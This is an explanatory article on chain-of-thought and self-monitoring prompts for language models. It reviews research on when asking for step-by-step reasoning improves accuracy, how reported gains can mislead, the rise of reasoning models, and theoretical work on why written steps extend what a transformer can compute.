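# Chain-of-thought and self-monitoring prompts: when they improve a language model's answers and when they change only the surface

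## What these prompts ask for and how they are judged

In chain-of-thought prompting, a user asks a large language model to write intermediate steps before its final answer, or shows it examples that do this. In a self-monitoring prompt, the user asks the model to track its confidence, check evidence, review an answer or keep a record of progress. Both kinds of prompt are ordinary text added to a question, and neither changes the model itself.

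The idea depends on how language models produce text. A model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and calculates a probability for every possible next token. The software around it picks one, appends it, and feeds the longer sequence back in. Always picking the most likely token gives much the same answer on every run, while picking at random according to the probabilities, called sampling, gives varied answers. Since each new token becomes part of the input, the model can use what it has already written. Once "23 − 20 = 3" is in the text, for example, it can use that 3 in later steps. A model that must answer at once has to do all the arithmetic within the calculation that produces the answer.

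### One problem under five prompts

In one short word problem, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and then buys 6 more. How many does it have now?

| Prompt | What the user adds | What the model might write |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | A solved problem that shows only its answer | The answer is 27. |
| "Think step by step" | "Let's think step by step." | 20 of the 23 apples went on lunch, which leaves 3. With 6 more there are 9. |
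| Worked examples | The same solved problem, with its steps written out | 23 − 20 = 3, and 3 + 6 = 9. The answer is 9. |
| Split into sub-questions | "How many were left after lunch? How many after the purchase?" | After lunch: 3. After the purchase: 9. |
| Self-monitoring | "List the figures you rely on, check the result, and give your confidence as a percentage." | Figures: 23, 20, 6. Result: 9. Check: 9 − 6 + 20 = 23. Confidence: 98%. |

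The problem, the wrong answer of 27 and the worked-example solution come from *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022). The other rows are illustrations. A leading model of 2026 should get this sum right under all five prompts.

In direct answering, the model gives its answer without writing out any steps. When it does write steps, they are called the rationale. Researchers call a prompt with worked examples "few-shot" and one without them "zero-shot", so "Let's think step by step" on its own is zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting.

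The last row needs more caution than the others. Its "98%" is a stated confidence, a probability or phrase expressing certainty in the answer, and the model generates it token by token like the rest of its output. The word "check" can also appear whether or not the text after it tests anything. Here the text does test the answer, by running the sum backwards and arriving at 23. A reader would find it much harder to tell whether a check was real in an answer about contract law or a patient's symptoms.

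People write such prompts for real work. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, the company's guide for users of its Claude models, recommends one for complex research tasks. The prompt tells the model to develop competing hypotheses, record confidence levels in its notes, criticise its own plan regularly and break the task down. The guide does not report any measured effect of the prompt.

Researchers often group these instructions under "metacognition", the psychologists' word for watching and steering one's own thinking. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) separates monitoring (judging how sure one is, or how far along) from control (changing plan or effort as a result). It also notes that papers on language models often use "metacognition" for plain reflect-and-revise prompts, which fit the psychological concept only loosely. The prompt "State your confidence",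 for example, requires only monitoring, so a model can follow it without changing its answer.

Self-review, a self-monitoring prompt with its own research literature, is also called intrinsic self-correction. The model reconsiders its answer in a second pass with no new information. Whether this helps depends on the recovery rate, which is the share of wrong answers that the review corrects, and the harm rate, which is the share of right answers that it makes wrong.

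### From worked examples to reasoning models

Wei and colleagues at Google Research wrote out solutions to eight word problems by hand and put them before each test question. Their largest model, PaLM 540B, has 540 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. On their main test, a collection of grade-school math problems called GSM8K, PaLM solved 18% of the problems when the examples showed only answers and 57% when they also showed the steps. The previous best, 55%, came from a GPT-3 model trained specially for the task and a second model that checked its solutions.

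The gain had limits from the start. Models well below about 100 billion parameters wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than when they answered directly, and on single-step problems the benefit was tiny or negative. The minimum model size has since fallen, and the 2026 book *Agentic Large Language Models* attributes this to better methods and to developers training smaller models specifically to write steps.

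A few months later, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) showed in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* that the examples were optional. They added one sentence, "Let's think step by step", to each question. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. They called the model twice per question. In the first call, the model wrote a rationale. In the second, it received that rationale followed by a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and completed the sentence. Eight worked examples gave higher accuracy, 93.0% on MultiArith and 48.7% on GSM8K, but someone had to write them, and examples from an unrelated task lost most of their benefit on MultiArith.

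Chain-of-thought reasoning began as a prompting technique, and developers later built it into training. A reasoning model is trained to produce a long rationale before answering, without being asked. OpenAI announced the first well-known one, o1, in September 2024. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outcomes, taught o1 to break hard steps into simpler ones, correct its mistakes and change approach when stuck. o1 averaged 74% on the 2024 AIME, an exam for the strongest American high-school math students, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o averaged 12%.

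OpenAI published little about the training. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) described a comparable process in detail. The Chinese company started from a base model and a short template that told it to write a reasoning process first and the answer second, which is itself a bare chain-of-thought prompt. For each question the training software drew 16 attempts. An attempt earned reward for a correct final answer and for putting its reasoning inside the required tags, and the software then scored it against the other attempts at the same question:

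score = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training made attempts with positive scores more likely and attempts with negative scores less likely. Nobody supplied worked solutions or graded the reasoning steps. The rationales still grew longer over about 10,000 training steps, and re-checking and alternative approaches became common in them. AIME accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The rationales from this version of the model, called R1-Zero, were hard to read and mixed English and Chinese, so DeepSeek-AI added further training to fix these problems.

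By late 2026, leading models reason step by step by default. Anthropic lists Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 among the models whose thinking is always on, and warns that they may decline a prompt that asks them to write out their reasoning. OpenAI lets users set a "reasoning effort", but GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol do not accept the setting "none". OpenAI's older guide for models such as o3, *Reasoning best practices*, already called "think step by step" unnecessary for reasoning models and said it could sometimes hinder them. Checking has also become built in. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* describes GPT-6 Astra as so thorough in testing its own code that the suggested prompt limits the tests.

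The old instruction is still useful when reasoning is off. GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna still accept "none" as a reasoning setting, which suits work where speed matters most. For GPT-5.4, whose default was "none", OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4* recommended encouraging the model to outline its steps before answering. The same instruction can therefore be useful, redundant or unwelcome depending on the setting, so a claim that it "works" is not very informative unless it specifies the model and the mode.

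### What "improve" can mean

Most papers report average accuracy, the share of test questions answered correctly. Users may care about at least four other things.

Consistency is whether the model gets the same question right on repeated tries. Suppose two models both average 80% on 100 questions, but one always solves the same 80 while the other has an 80% chance on every question. Over five tries, the first gets 80 questions right every time, and the second gets only about 33 right every time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The average doesn't show this difference, which may determine whether a model is usable in a process that runs unattended.

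Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often its answers are right. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 90% confidence, about nine in ten of them are correct. A prompt could improve calibration without changing accuracy, and that would still help anyone who must decide which answers to double-check.

A prompt is robust to rewording if its benefit survives a change of phrase. Kojima and colleagues tried 16 different additions on MultiArith, where the model scored 17.7% with the plain question. The nine that encouraged reasoning all helped, but by very different amounts. "Let's think step by step" reached 78.7%, "Let's think like a detective step by step" 70.3%, a bare "Let's think" 57.5%, and "The answer is after the proof" 45.7%. "Abrakadabra!" scored 15.5%, so extra words alone did not help. The best of the nine scored 33 points higher than the weakest,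 so someone who paraphrased the well-known instruction from memory could have lost a good part of its benefit. Worked examples held up better in one respect. When Wei and colleagues had three people write the steps independently, every version beat direct answering by a wide margin.

The remaining sense of improvement is lower cost at the same accuracy. The rationale for the apple problem takes a couple of dozen tokens, while a direct answer takes a handful. Reasoning models use far more. OpenAI says the hidden reasoning behind a response can take anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, which it bills as output although the user never sees them.

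A surface technique is a prompt that changes how an answer looks (its length, its tone, the checks or the confidence it reports) without making it more accurate, better calibrated or more robust. Whether a prompt is a surface technique depends on the model and the task. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested "Let's think step by step" on GSM8K with three models of seven or eight billion parameters. The prompt raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1, a general-purpose model, from 67.3% to 81.4%. Mathstral, a model trained for mathematics, already wrote out its steps without being asked, and its accuracy rose from 83.8% to 86.1%. After a few more years of such training, the prompt could plausibly have no effect on accuracy.

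### How a gain can mislead

Results can show a large gain even when the prompt did little to improve the model's reasoning. The usual causes are answer format, extra sampling and a weak baseline.

The format of an answer affects its score because the marking is usually done by a program, which searches the model's text for an answer in an expected form and counts anything else as wrong. Kojima and colleagues tested step-by-step prompting on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that each require several facts. With one phrase to prompt for the final answer, direct answering scored 12.7% and step-by-step prompting scored 54.8%. With the plainer phrase "The answer is", the scores were 54.3% and 52.3%, so the 42-point gain disappeared. Blind guessing would score about 50%, so a result of 12.7% suggests that most answers were in a form the program could not read. On MultiArith, the gain was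 61 points with one phrase and 57 with the other, which is good reason to think it was real.

Pushkin and colleagues found an even larger difference with Qwen2.5, another of their three models. Given one worked example, it scored 3.0% when the marking program searched for a number after four hash signs, the data set's own convention, and 86.9% when a follow-up prompt asked for the number alone. A researcher who saw only the 3.0% and then added an instruction about answer format could have mistaken the resulting gain for better reasoning.

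Extra sampling is harder to spot because it does produce more right answers. In a majority vote, also called self-consistency, the user samples several answers to one question and takes the most frequent. In experiments by Kojima and colleagues, PaLM 540B scored 43.0% on GSM8K with step-by-step prompting alone and 70.1% with a majority vote added. Reasoning models gain as well: o1 went from 74% to 83% on the AIME with 64 samples per problem. If a new method makes several calls to the model and the method it is compared with makes only one, some or all of the difference may come from the additional attempts, which don't require the new prompt. A matched-compute comparison avoids this problem by letting both methods generate about the same amount of text or make the same number of calls.

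A method looks better than it is when it is compared with something worse than what a sensible user would already do. Even the classic results depend on the baseline. "Let's think step by step" gained 61 points on MultiArith over the bare question, but 45 over a prompt with eight solved problems without steps, which scored 33.8%. For newer models, the customary baseline can be the weak one. Developers still often report GSM8K scores with worked examples drawn from the data set, but in tests by Pushkin and colleagues, Mathstral scored at most 74.2% with such examples and 83.8% with the question alone. They suspect that imitating the examples' style and format distracts a model that already writes good steps. They tested three fairly small models on one set of problems, so how far the pattern extends is open. If a new prompt took Mathstral to 80%, it would look like a gain of nearly six points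 over the worked examples, but a user who had been typing in the plain question would lose almost four points by adopting it.

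## When asking for step-by-step reasoning raises accuracy

Asking for steps raises accuracy most when a problem needs calculation or formal logic, and when the model would not have written steps on its own. On many other tasks the request makes little difference, and on a few it lowers accuracy.

### Which tasks benefit

In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and kept the 110 that compared step-by-step prompting with direct answering on the same model and data. These papers contained 1,218 comparisons on 264 datasets. Step-by-step prompting raised accuracy by an average of 14.2 percentage points on symbolic tasks (sorting words, tracking objects and other problems that a short program could solve), 12.3 on math and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, including commonsense questions, reading comprehension and translation,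 accuracy averaged 56.8% with steps and 56.1% without. Sprague and colleagues did not count this 0.7-point difference as a success because the comparisons did not give both methods equal compute.

Published results may overstate the benefit, since researchers tend to try a technique where they expect it to work. The team therefore ran its own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets, telling each model either to reason step by step or to answer immediately. For each model and dataset, the team adapted the program that extracts the answers, so unreadable answers explain little of the difference in accuracy between the two instructions.

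| Type of task | Example | Direct answering | Step by step | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | Grade-school word problems | 22.6% | 50.2% | 27.6 |
| Symbolic | Drawing conclusions from stated rules | 45.2% | 56.1% | 10.9 |
| Knowledge | Exam questions on academic subjects | 73.3% | 77.5% | 4.2 |
| Soft reasoning | Murder mysteries, law-school admission questions | 58.3% | 60.3% | 2.0 |
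| Commonsense | Where would you find magazines alongside other printed works? | 74.8% | 75.7% | 0.9 |

Only 59 of the 182 comparisons behind the last three rows showed a statistically significant gain. Of those, 26 came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects, and its harder successor, MMLU Pro. To explain these 26 gains, Sprague and colleagues separated the questions by whether an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's response. On MMLU Pro, step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 17.7 points. Questions with an equals sign made up 44% of the test and accounted for 17.1 of those points. On MMLU, Llama 3.1 70B gained only 1.9 points, 1.8 of them from the 11% of questions with an equals sign.

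The pattern is less consistent across all the models. On MMLU, questions with an equals sign accounted for 58% of GPT-4o's gain but only 10% of the gain for Llama 2 7B, an older and weaker model. The researchers also found no feature that predicted when step-by-step reasoning would help on the remaining questions. Still, a user can apply a rough version of the test by asking whether a person would need to write an equation. The subject of a question is a poorer guide. For instance, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on MMLU Pro's business questions rose from 29.4% to 45.6% because many of them involve calculations with money.

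Asking for step-by-step reasoning can help with problems that are written in ordinary prose but follow rules, though it doesn't help much if the model hasn't understood which steps to take. In one set of murder mysteries, the murderer is the suspect with a motive, the means and an opportunity, and a model has to find all three in a long story. Asking for steps raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 70.8% to 87.6%. On a companion set about assigning people to jobs, ten of the 14 models did worse with steps than without. Llama 3.1 70B fell from 66.8% to 65.2%. When the prompt also included one worked example, the same model scored 63.6% answering directly and 89.2% with steps. Sprague and colleagues suggest that the example explained the complicated final step of these problems more clearly than the instructions had.

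On reading comprehension passages from the LSAT (the American law-school admission test), however, eight of ten models lost accuracy when the worked examples in their prompts included reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 70.3% to 60.2%. Asking models to plan before writing improved their long written answers only mildly, as graded by another model.

The wording of the request mattered less in Sprague and colleagues' tests than it had in 2022, when Kojima and colleagues found a 33-point gap in accuracy between the best and worst phrases that encouraged reasoning. Sprague and colleagues tried four common phrasings with Llama 3.1 8B on seven datasets and found that the differences were small and none was consistently best.

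### Planning a solution and carrying it out

A model can fail a word problem by setting up the wrong calculation or by making a mistake in the right one. To separate these errors, Sprague and colleagues had models write a formal plan, which was a Python program for math problems and a set of logical statements for logic problems. The model then either answered straight from the plan or worked through it step by step. In another version, a Python interpreter ran the math plans and an automated theorem prover ran the logic plans. GPT-4o Mini's results depended heavily on the method of execution.

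| Method | GSM8K | GSM8K-Hard | ContextHub, deductive | FOLIO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 32.8% | 12.3% | 44.3% | 64.0% |
| Plan, then answer at once | 39.3% | 17.4% | 56.2% | 63.5% |
| Plan, then work through it | 92.0% | 51.5% | 63.2% | 70.4% |
| Ordinary step-by-step prompt | 94.2% | 52.2% | 59.2% | 70.4% |
| Plan, then run it in software | 90.5% | 70.4% | 90.7% | 62.6% |

GSM8K-Hard contains the grade-school math problems of GSM8K with larger numbers. On both sets, a plan alone gave only a small part of the gain from step-by-step reasoning, and the model did far better once it wrote out the working. Its step-by-step accuracy fell from 94.2% on GSM8K to 52.2% on GSM8K-Hard, although the problems needed the same plans. Software handled the larger numbers much more accurately.

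Sprague and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought prompting is a poor but universal approximation to a symbolic solver, software that carries out formal steps exactly. Their results support "universal" at least as well as "poor". A solver was clearly more accurate on GSM8K-Hard and the ContextHub deduction problems, but chain-of-thought was slightly more accurate on GSM8K for three of the four models tested, and on FOLIO for all four. A solver is useful only if the model can translate the problem into a form the solver can run. On FOLIO, the theorem prover could not run a quarter of GPT-4o Mini's plans, and the researchers replaced those answers with random guesses.

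All these models predate reasoning models, and the newest included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024. The results therefore apply most directly to older models and to models with reasoning turned off.

### Models that already write steps

Sprague and colleagues compared step-by-step reasoning with an instruction to answer immediately, which few people would type. This baseline makes the gain look large. Llama 3.1 8B went from 18.5% to 85.4% on GSM8K, a gain of 67 points. Pushkin and colleagues tested a Llama 3.1 model of about that size against a baseline with no instruction about how to answer, and "Let's think step by step" added 14 points. The smaller figure is the better estimate for someone who would otherwise have typed the plain question.

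Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, tested both baselines. The team, based mainly at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 PhD-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They gave each question to eight models under three conditions:

- **Direct:** "Answer directly without any explanation or thinking. Just provide the answer."
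- **Step by step:** "Think step by step."
- **Default:** the question with no added instruction, and no required answer format.

Each model answered each question 25 times per condition, so the researchers could measure both its average accuracy and how many questions it got right every time. The table shows the change from the direct prompt to the step-by-step prompt, in percentage points.

| Model | Average accuracy | Questions right in all 25 tries |
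|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | +13.5 | Significant fall |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +11.7 | +10.1 |
| GPT-4o | Between +4.4 and +11.7 | No significant change |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Between +4.4 and +11.7 | −17.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | +4.4, not significant | Significant fall |
| o4-mini (reasoning) | +3.1 | No significant change |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | +2.9 | No significant change |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (reasoning) | −3.3 | −13.1 |

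Step-by-step reasoning can make a model more accurate on average but less dependable. Suppose a test has two questions, and a model tries each one 25 times. Answering directly, it gets the easy question right all 25 times and the hard one 5 times, for an accuracy of 60% (30 out of 50). Reasoning in steps, it gets the easy question right 23 times and the hard one 17 times, for an accuracy of 80% (40 out of 50). Its average has risen by 20 percentage points, but it no longer gets any question right every time.

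Whether this is a good trade depends on how someone uses the answers. With steps, the model in the example gets both questions right more often than not, so a majority vote over enough tries would probably give the right answer to each. With direct answering, a vote would give the wrong answer to the hard question if the wrong tries agreed with one another. But a company that runs each question once, with nobody checking, may care more about the two new errors on a question the model always got right when it answered directly.

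The gains are even smaller when the comparison is with the default condition, in which the model gets only the plain question. Meincke and colleagues found that many then-recent models wrote some reasoning without being asked, and for these models an explicit request made little difference. Part of the apparent benefit of "Think step by step" therefore came from comparing it with a prompt that stopped models from writing out the reasoning they would normally include. The experiment covers only one set of hard science questions, and the models are now old, but a user of any model can repeat the comparison with the plain question.

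A later experiment separates trained reasoning from the typed instruction more directly. *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models* (Salah and Muneer, 2026) tested Grok-4.1 on 39 olympiad-level math problems with its built-in reasoning on or off, and with or without the sentence "Solve this step by step." Each combination was run at four settings of temperature, which controls how random the sampling is. Turning reasoning on raised accuracy from 4–9% to 54–56%, depending on temperature. With reasoning on, the effect of adding the sentence ranged from an 8-point loss to an 8-point gain.

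Salah and Muneer interpret those swings as evidence that the best prompt depends on the temperature. That seems too strong, since the model tried each problem only once per condition and 8 points is only three problems. Across the four temperatures, the model answered correctly in 87 of 156 attempts without the sentence and 85 of 156 with it. The sentence also didn't make up for turning off built-in reasoning. With reasoning off, the model answered correctly in only 23 of 312 attempts. Half of those attempts included the sentence, so even if all 23 correct answers came from that half, accuracy with the sentence would have been only 15%.

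### Where reasoning can lower accuracy

Psychologists have found that putting thoughts into words can make people worse at some tasks. People who study strings of letters generated by hidden rules can often tell which new strings follow the rules, but they get worse at this after trying to describe what they learned. Describing a face can make it harder to recognise later. When people have to explain why examples belong to a category, they tend to look for a general rule, and this misleads them if the category has exceptions.

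Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, used findings of this kind to look for tasks on which chain-of-thought prompting would fail. They chose six tasks on which deliberation hurts people and gave versions of them to language models and to models that also accept images. Chain-of-thought prompting significantly lowered accuracy on three, which involved learning statistical patterns implicitly, recognising images, and classifying things by a pattern with exceptions. On the other three, it helped some models, hurt others or made no difference. Human performance is therefore useful for finding tasks on which chain-of-thought prompting might lower accuracy, but only half of the tasks chosen this way showed a clear loss.

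The largest drop that Liu and colleagues report, 36.3 points, is from GPT-4o to OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model. This is good evidence that a reasoning model can do much worse than an ordinary one on a particular task. But the models' training may have differed in other ways, so the figure doesn't estimate how much accuracy a user would lose by adding "think step by step" to a prompt.

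Tests on later models used different tasks but also found mixed effects. *BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, compared models with and without extended thinking and found that thinking helped with questions about what a speaker means, where a model must look past the literal words. It hurt on some wording tricks and everyday physics questions, where the model's first answer was sometimes right and further reasoning could change it.

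*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) looked at theory-of-mind questions, which ask what other people know or believe. Reasoning models failed more often when they reasoned for a long time. On its own, this is weak evidence that length causes errors, because models also write more on harder questions. But limiting thinking tokens reduced the problem, which makes a causal effect more likely. The paper also found that models often started from the multiple-choice options and looked for a justification. Making them reason to an answer before matching it to an option made them less likely to choose wrong options.

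Other researchers have found that accuracy first rises with the length of the reasoning and then falls. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reviews this work and cites a study by Wu and colleagues in which the best length became shorter as models became more capable. Advice to "think longer" would then become outdated as models improve, although a stronger model may still need long reasoning on problems that are hard for it.

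In models that use tools, extra thinking can also replace a useful action. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes cases in which a model did a calculation in its reasoning and got it wrong, while the same model without thinking ran the calculation as code and got it right. In another case, the model decided, without searching, that an online document was inaccessible. These individual failures don't establish how often thinking has this effect, but they give a user reason to ask for the calculation or search directly instead of asking for more thought.

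### Images and simple questions

The problem with images persisted in models from late 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. In one, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and must count those in the foreground with no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in groups of four close variants to reveal when a model solves one version but fails another.

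The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required them to be right consistently, across repeated tries and all the variants, the average fell to 85.8%. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the remaining wrong answers, and additional reasoning helped far less on visual tasks than on text and symbolic ones. The model may misread the picture at the start and then base its later steps on the wrong count or colour.

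The 73% figure partly reflects how the researchers chose the questions. At least one of five existing models had to get each original question wrong, which removed the kinds of question those models had already mastered. The figure therefore shows where the remaining errors are concentrated, not how often models misread ordinary images. The extra reasoning was also built into the models, so the test does not directly measure the effect of asking for steps in a prompt.

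Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) found a similar result with scientific images. It gave models 161 tasks and tools for running code and inspecting images. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 60% and GPT-6.1 Sol 59%, although Claude made 3.6 times as many tool calls per task. These are different models, so Claude might have done worse with fewer calls. But the result does mean that a long record of inspections is not a reliable sign of a better answer.

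### What the extra reasoning costs

In the tests by Sprague and colleagues, direct answers appeared within the first 60 characters of a response. When models wrote out their steps, the answer to a GSM8K problem came after roughly 300 to 650 characters, depending on the model, and the answer to a job-assignment problem often came after about 2,000. Users have to wait while the model generates this text.

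Meincke and colleagues found that the step-by-step prompt added 5 to 15 seconds per request for models without built-in reasoning, making responses take 35% to 600% longer than direct answers. For reasoning models, which gained less accuracy, it added 10 to 20 seconds, or 20% to 80%. Over 1,000 questions run one after another, Gemini 2.0 Flash's gain of 13.5 points would mean 135 more right answers, with about 40 seconds to two minutes of added time for each. o4-mini's gain of 3.1 points would mean 31 more, with five to eleven minutes for each. Someone with a single difficult question may happily wait 20 seconds, but the difference matters in a service that handles thousands.

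Reasoning models can waste time even without a step-by-step prompt. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites research in which they produced tens or even hundreds of times as much text as ordinary models on trivial problems, for little gain in accuracy. Some kept reasoning after being told to "answer directly", or discarded a correct answer they had been given and started again. Lowering the reasoning setting, where the developer offers one, is therefore a more dependable way to save money than typing "be quick".

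### Choosing whether to ask

Guidance from OpenAI and Anthropic mostly agrees with these experiments that asking for steps in the prompt can help when reasoning is off, but is redundant or even inadvisable when it is on. The plain question is therefore a sensible default for a reasoning model, and the effort setting is the first thing to try for more or less thinking.

The table below gives starting points based on the evidence. The advice on math is the best supported, while the advice on images and on patterns that are hard to put into words is based on fewer experiments and is more likely to change with new models.

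| Task | Older model, or reasoning turned off | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, algebra or formal logic | Ask for steps. Run large calculations in code. | Use the plain question. Try more effort if answers are wrong. |
| A prose problem with definite rules, such as assigning staff to jobs | Ask for steps, and include a worked example if the procedure is complicated. | State the rules clearly and leave out "think step by step". |
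| Factual recall, everyday common sense or reading comprehension | Use the plain question. | Use the plain question with low effort. |
| Counting or recognising things in an image | Don't expect steps to fix a misreading. Check the image. | Expect less from extra effort than on text. Check the image. |
| A pattern that is hard to describe, or a rule with exceptions | Compare direct answers with step-by-step answers on known cases. | Compare low and high effort on known cases. |
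| Any task where the model must be right every time | Run each test question repeatedly before adding the request. | Leave the request out unless repeated runs show a gain. |

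## What the written steps contribute to the answer

Step-by-step prompting helps most with math and formal logic, and any explanation of how it works has to account for that. Researchers have proposed three main explanations, which make different predictions.

| Account | What the steps do | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | They carry out work that the model cannot finish in the calculation behind a single token. | Steps help most when each one needs the result of the one before. Changing an intermediate result changes the answer. |
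| Context | They put relevant words and facts into the text that the model answers from. | The content of the steps matters, but their order matters little. |
| Habit | They set up a format in which training taught the model to answer well. | Text in the familiar format helps even if its logic is wrong. Changing a step leaves the answer alone. |

The steps in a single rationale can contribute to the answer in more than one way. In a medical question, for example, the model might first recall a fact about a drug and then use it to calculate a dose.

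### Why some problems need written steps

Today's leading language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. To produce a token, the model makes one pass through the stack. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets every position in the text draw on earlier positions, so one layer can do many computations in parallel. But a result that first appears in layer 10 is available only to layer 11 and above. When each step of a problem needs the result of the previous one, the number of layers limits how many steps fit into one pass.

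Writing down an intermediate result gets around this limit, because the next pass can use the written token from the first layer onwards. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe this as resetting the depth of the intermediate result to zero.

Take a table that replaces each digit with another:

| Digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
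|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 3 | 7 | 9 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 4 |

Suppose a model must start at 4 and apply the table eight times. If it writes each result, it produces 1, 7, 5, 0, 3, 8, 6, 2, and the answer is 2. On each pass, the model only has to find the latest digit in the table and copy the digit below it. Eight hundred lookups would take a hundred times as many tokens, but no single pass would get harder.

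If the model has to answer immediately, all eight lookups must happen in the pass that produces the first token. The obvious method needs at least one layer per lookup, because the model can't look up 7 until it has found 7. But the model could instead start by working out, for all ten digits in parallel, where two lookups lead (4 goes to 7, 7 goes to 0, and so on). Combining that table with itself gives the results of four lookups, and doing so again gives eight, so the model needs three rounds instead of eight. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) proves that for a closely related task, a transformer needs about log₂ *k* + 2 layers to make *k* jumps, which is five layers for eight jumps and eleven for 800.

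A model with a few dozen layers could therefore handle the example without writing anything. The limit applies when the chain of steps keeps growing and the number of layers doesn't. In *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) proved this for evaluating arithmetic expressions and solving systems of linear equations. With any fixed number of layers, a model that answers directly fails once the problems are long enough, unless its size grows faster than any polynomial in the length of the problem. If the model writes out its steps, five layers are enough for arithmetic expressions of any length, and four for the equations. The proof that direct answering fails assumes a standard conjecture in complexity theory, TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, which is roughly that circuits with a fixed number of layers cannot do everything that is possible for circuits whose depth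 grows slowly with the input.

How much the model writes also matters. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, compared different numbers of steps for an input of *n* tokens:

- With about log *n* steps (on the order of ten for a thousand tokens), a transformer gains very little.
- With about *n* steps, it can imitate any finite automaton, a machine that reads symbols one at a time and updates a single state. Repeated lookup is a task of this kind.
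- With a number of steps that is polynomial in *n*, it can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

Li and colleagues tested the idea by training small transformers from scratch. In one task, the model had to work out the combined effect of a series of rearrangements of five objects. It was right about 20% of the time without written steps, the rate expected from guessing among five options, but it learned the task with them. Because training examples with steps also contain more information, the researchers trained another version to predict the partial results without being able to feed them back into its input. That version failed too, which means the benefit came from reusing the written results. Adding numbers and keeping the remainder is a task that a model can do largely in parallel, and shallow models trained to predict the partial results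 managed it without writing steps as long as the inputs were fairly short.

### What the theorems leave open

These theorems are about what a model could do with some setting of its parameters. They don't show that ordinary training finds that setting, or that a model will produce the right steps when someone types "think step by step". A written step can also be wrong, and later steps then build on the error.

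Another limitation of the impossibility results is that they apply only to inputs that are "long enough". In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, Kurtulush (2026) calculated this length for a related theorem and a Qwen model with seven billion parameters. The prompt would have to be so long that its token count has more than 10³⁴ digits. The test questions in the same study were between a few hundred and a few thousand tokens long, so the theorem cannot explain why models get them wrong.

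Trained models fail well before they reach the theoretical limit. In *Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It*, Jin, Deng and Wang (2026) gave models short programs such as "K = apple, B = K, D = B" and asked for the value of D. Thirteen models that had to answer immediately could reliably follow only 1.4 to 3.6 such lines. Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, chose correctly among three possible answers 83.5% of the time with three lines and 54% with four.

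Jin and colleagues then froze the model and trained an addition to one of its layers, amounting to less than 0.01% of its parameters. Accuracy on 24-line programs rose from 15.5% to 99%. The existing layers could already do most of the computation, but ordinary training had not taught the model to use them this way. The addition was trained for this task, so it doesn't remove the need for written steps in general.

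*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, puts an upper bound on the longest chain of basic operations, such as additions and multiplications, that a model can perform between one written token and the next. For Gemma 3 27B, the bound is 11,662 operations at the maximum input length, and doubling the input adds only 20. The true maximum may be lower, and a single useful step such as a lookup takes many basic operations, but the bound still leaves room for far more than three lines of a program.

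The computation account therefore needs a small change before it fits real models. What matters in practice is how many dependent steps a model has learned to do in one pass, which is far fewer than its architecture allows. Two results support this version:

- Within a given test set, Kurtulush found that direct accuracy fell as the number of dependent steps rose, while step-by-step accuracy stayed roughly level.
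- *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that even the largest models in its tests could not multiply two 2 × 2 matrices without writing or thinking first. This takes eight multiplications and four additions, and the multiplications don't depend on one another.

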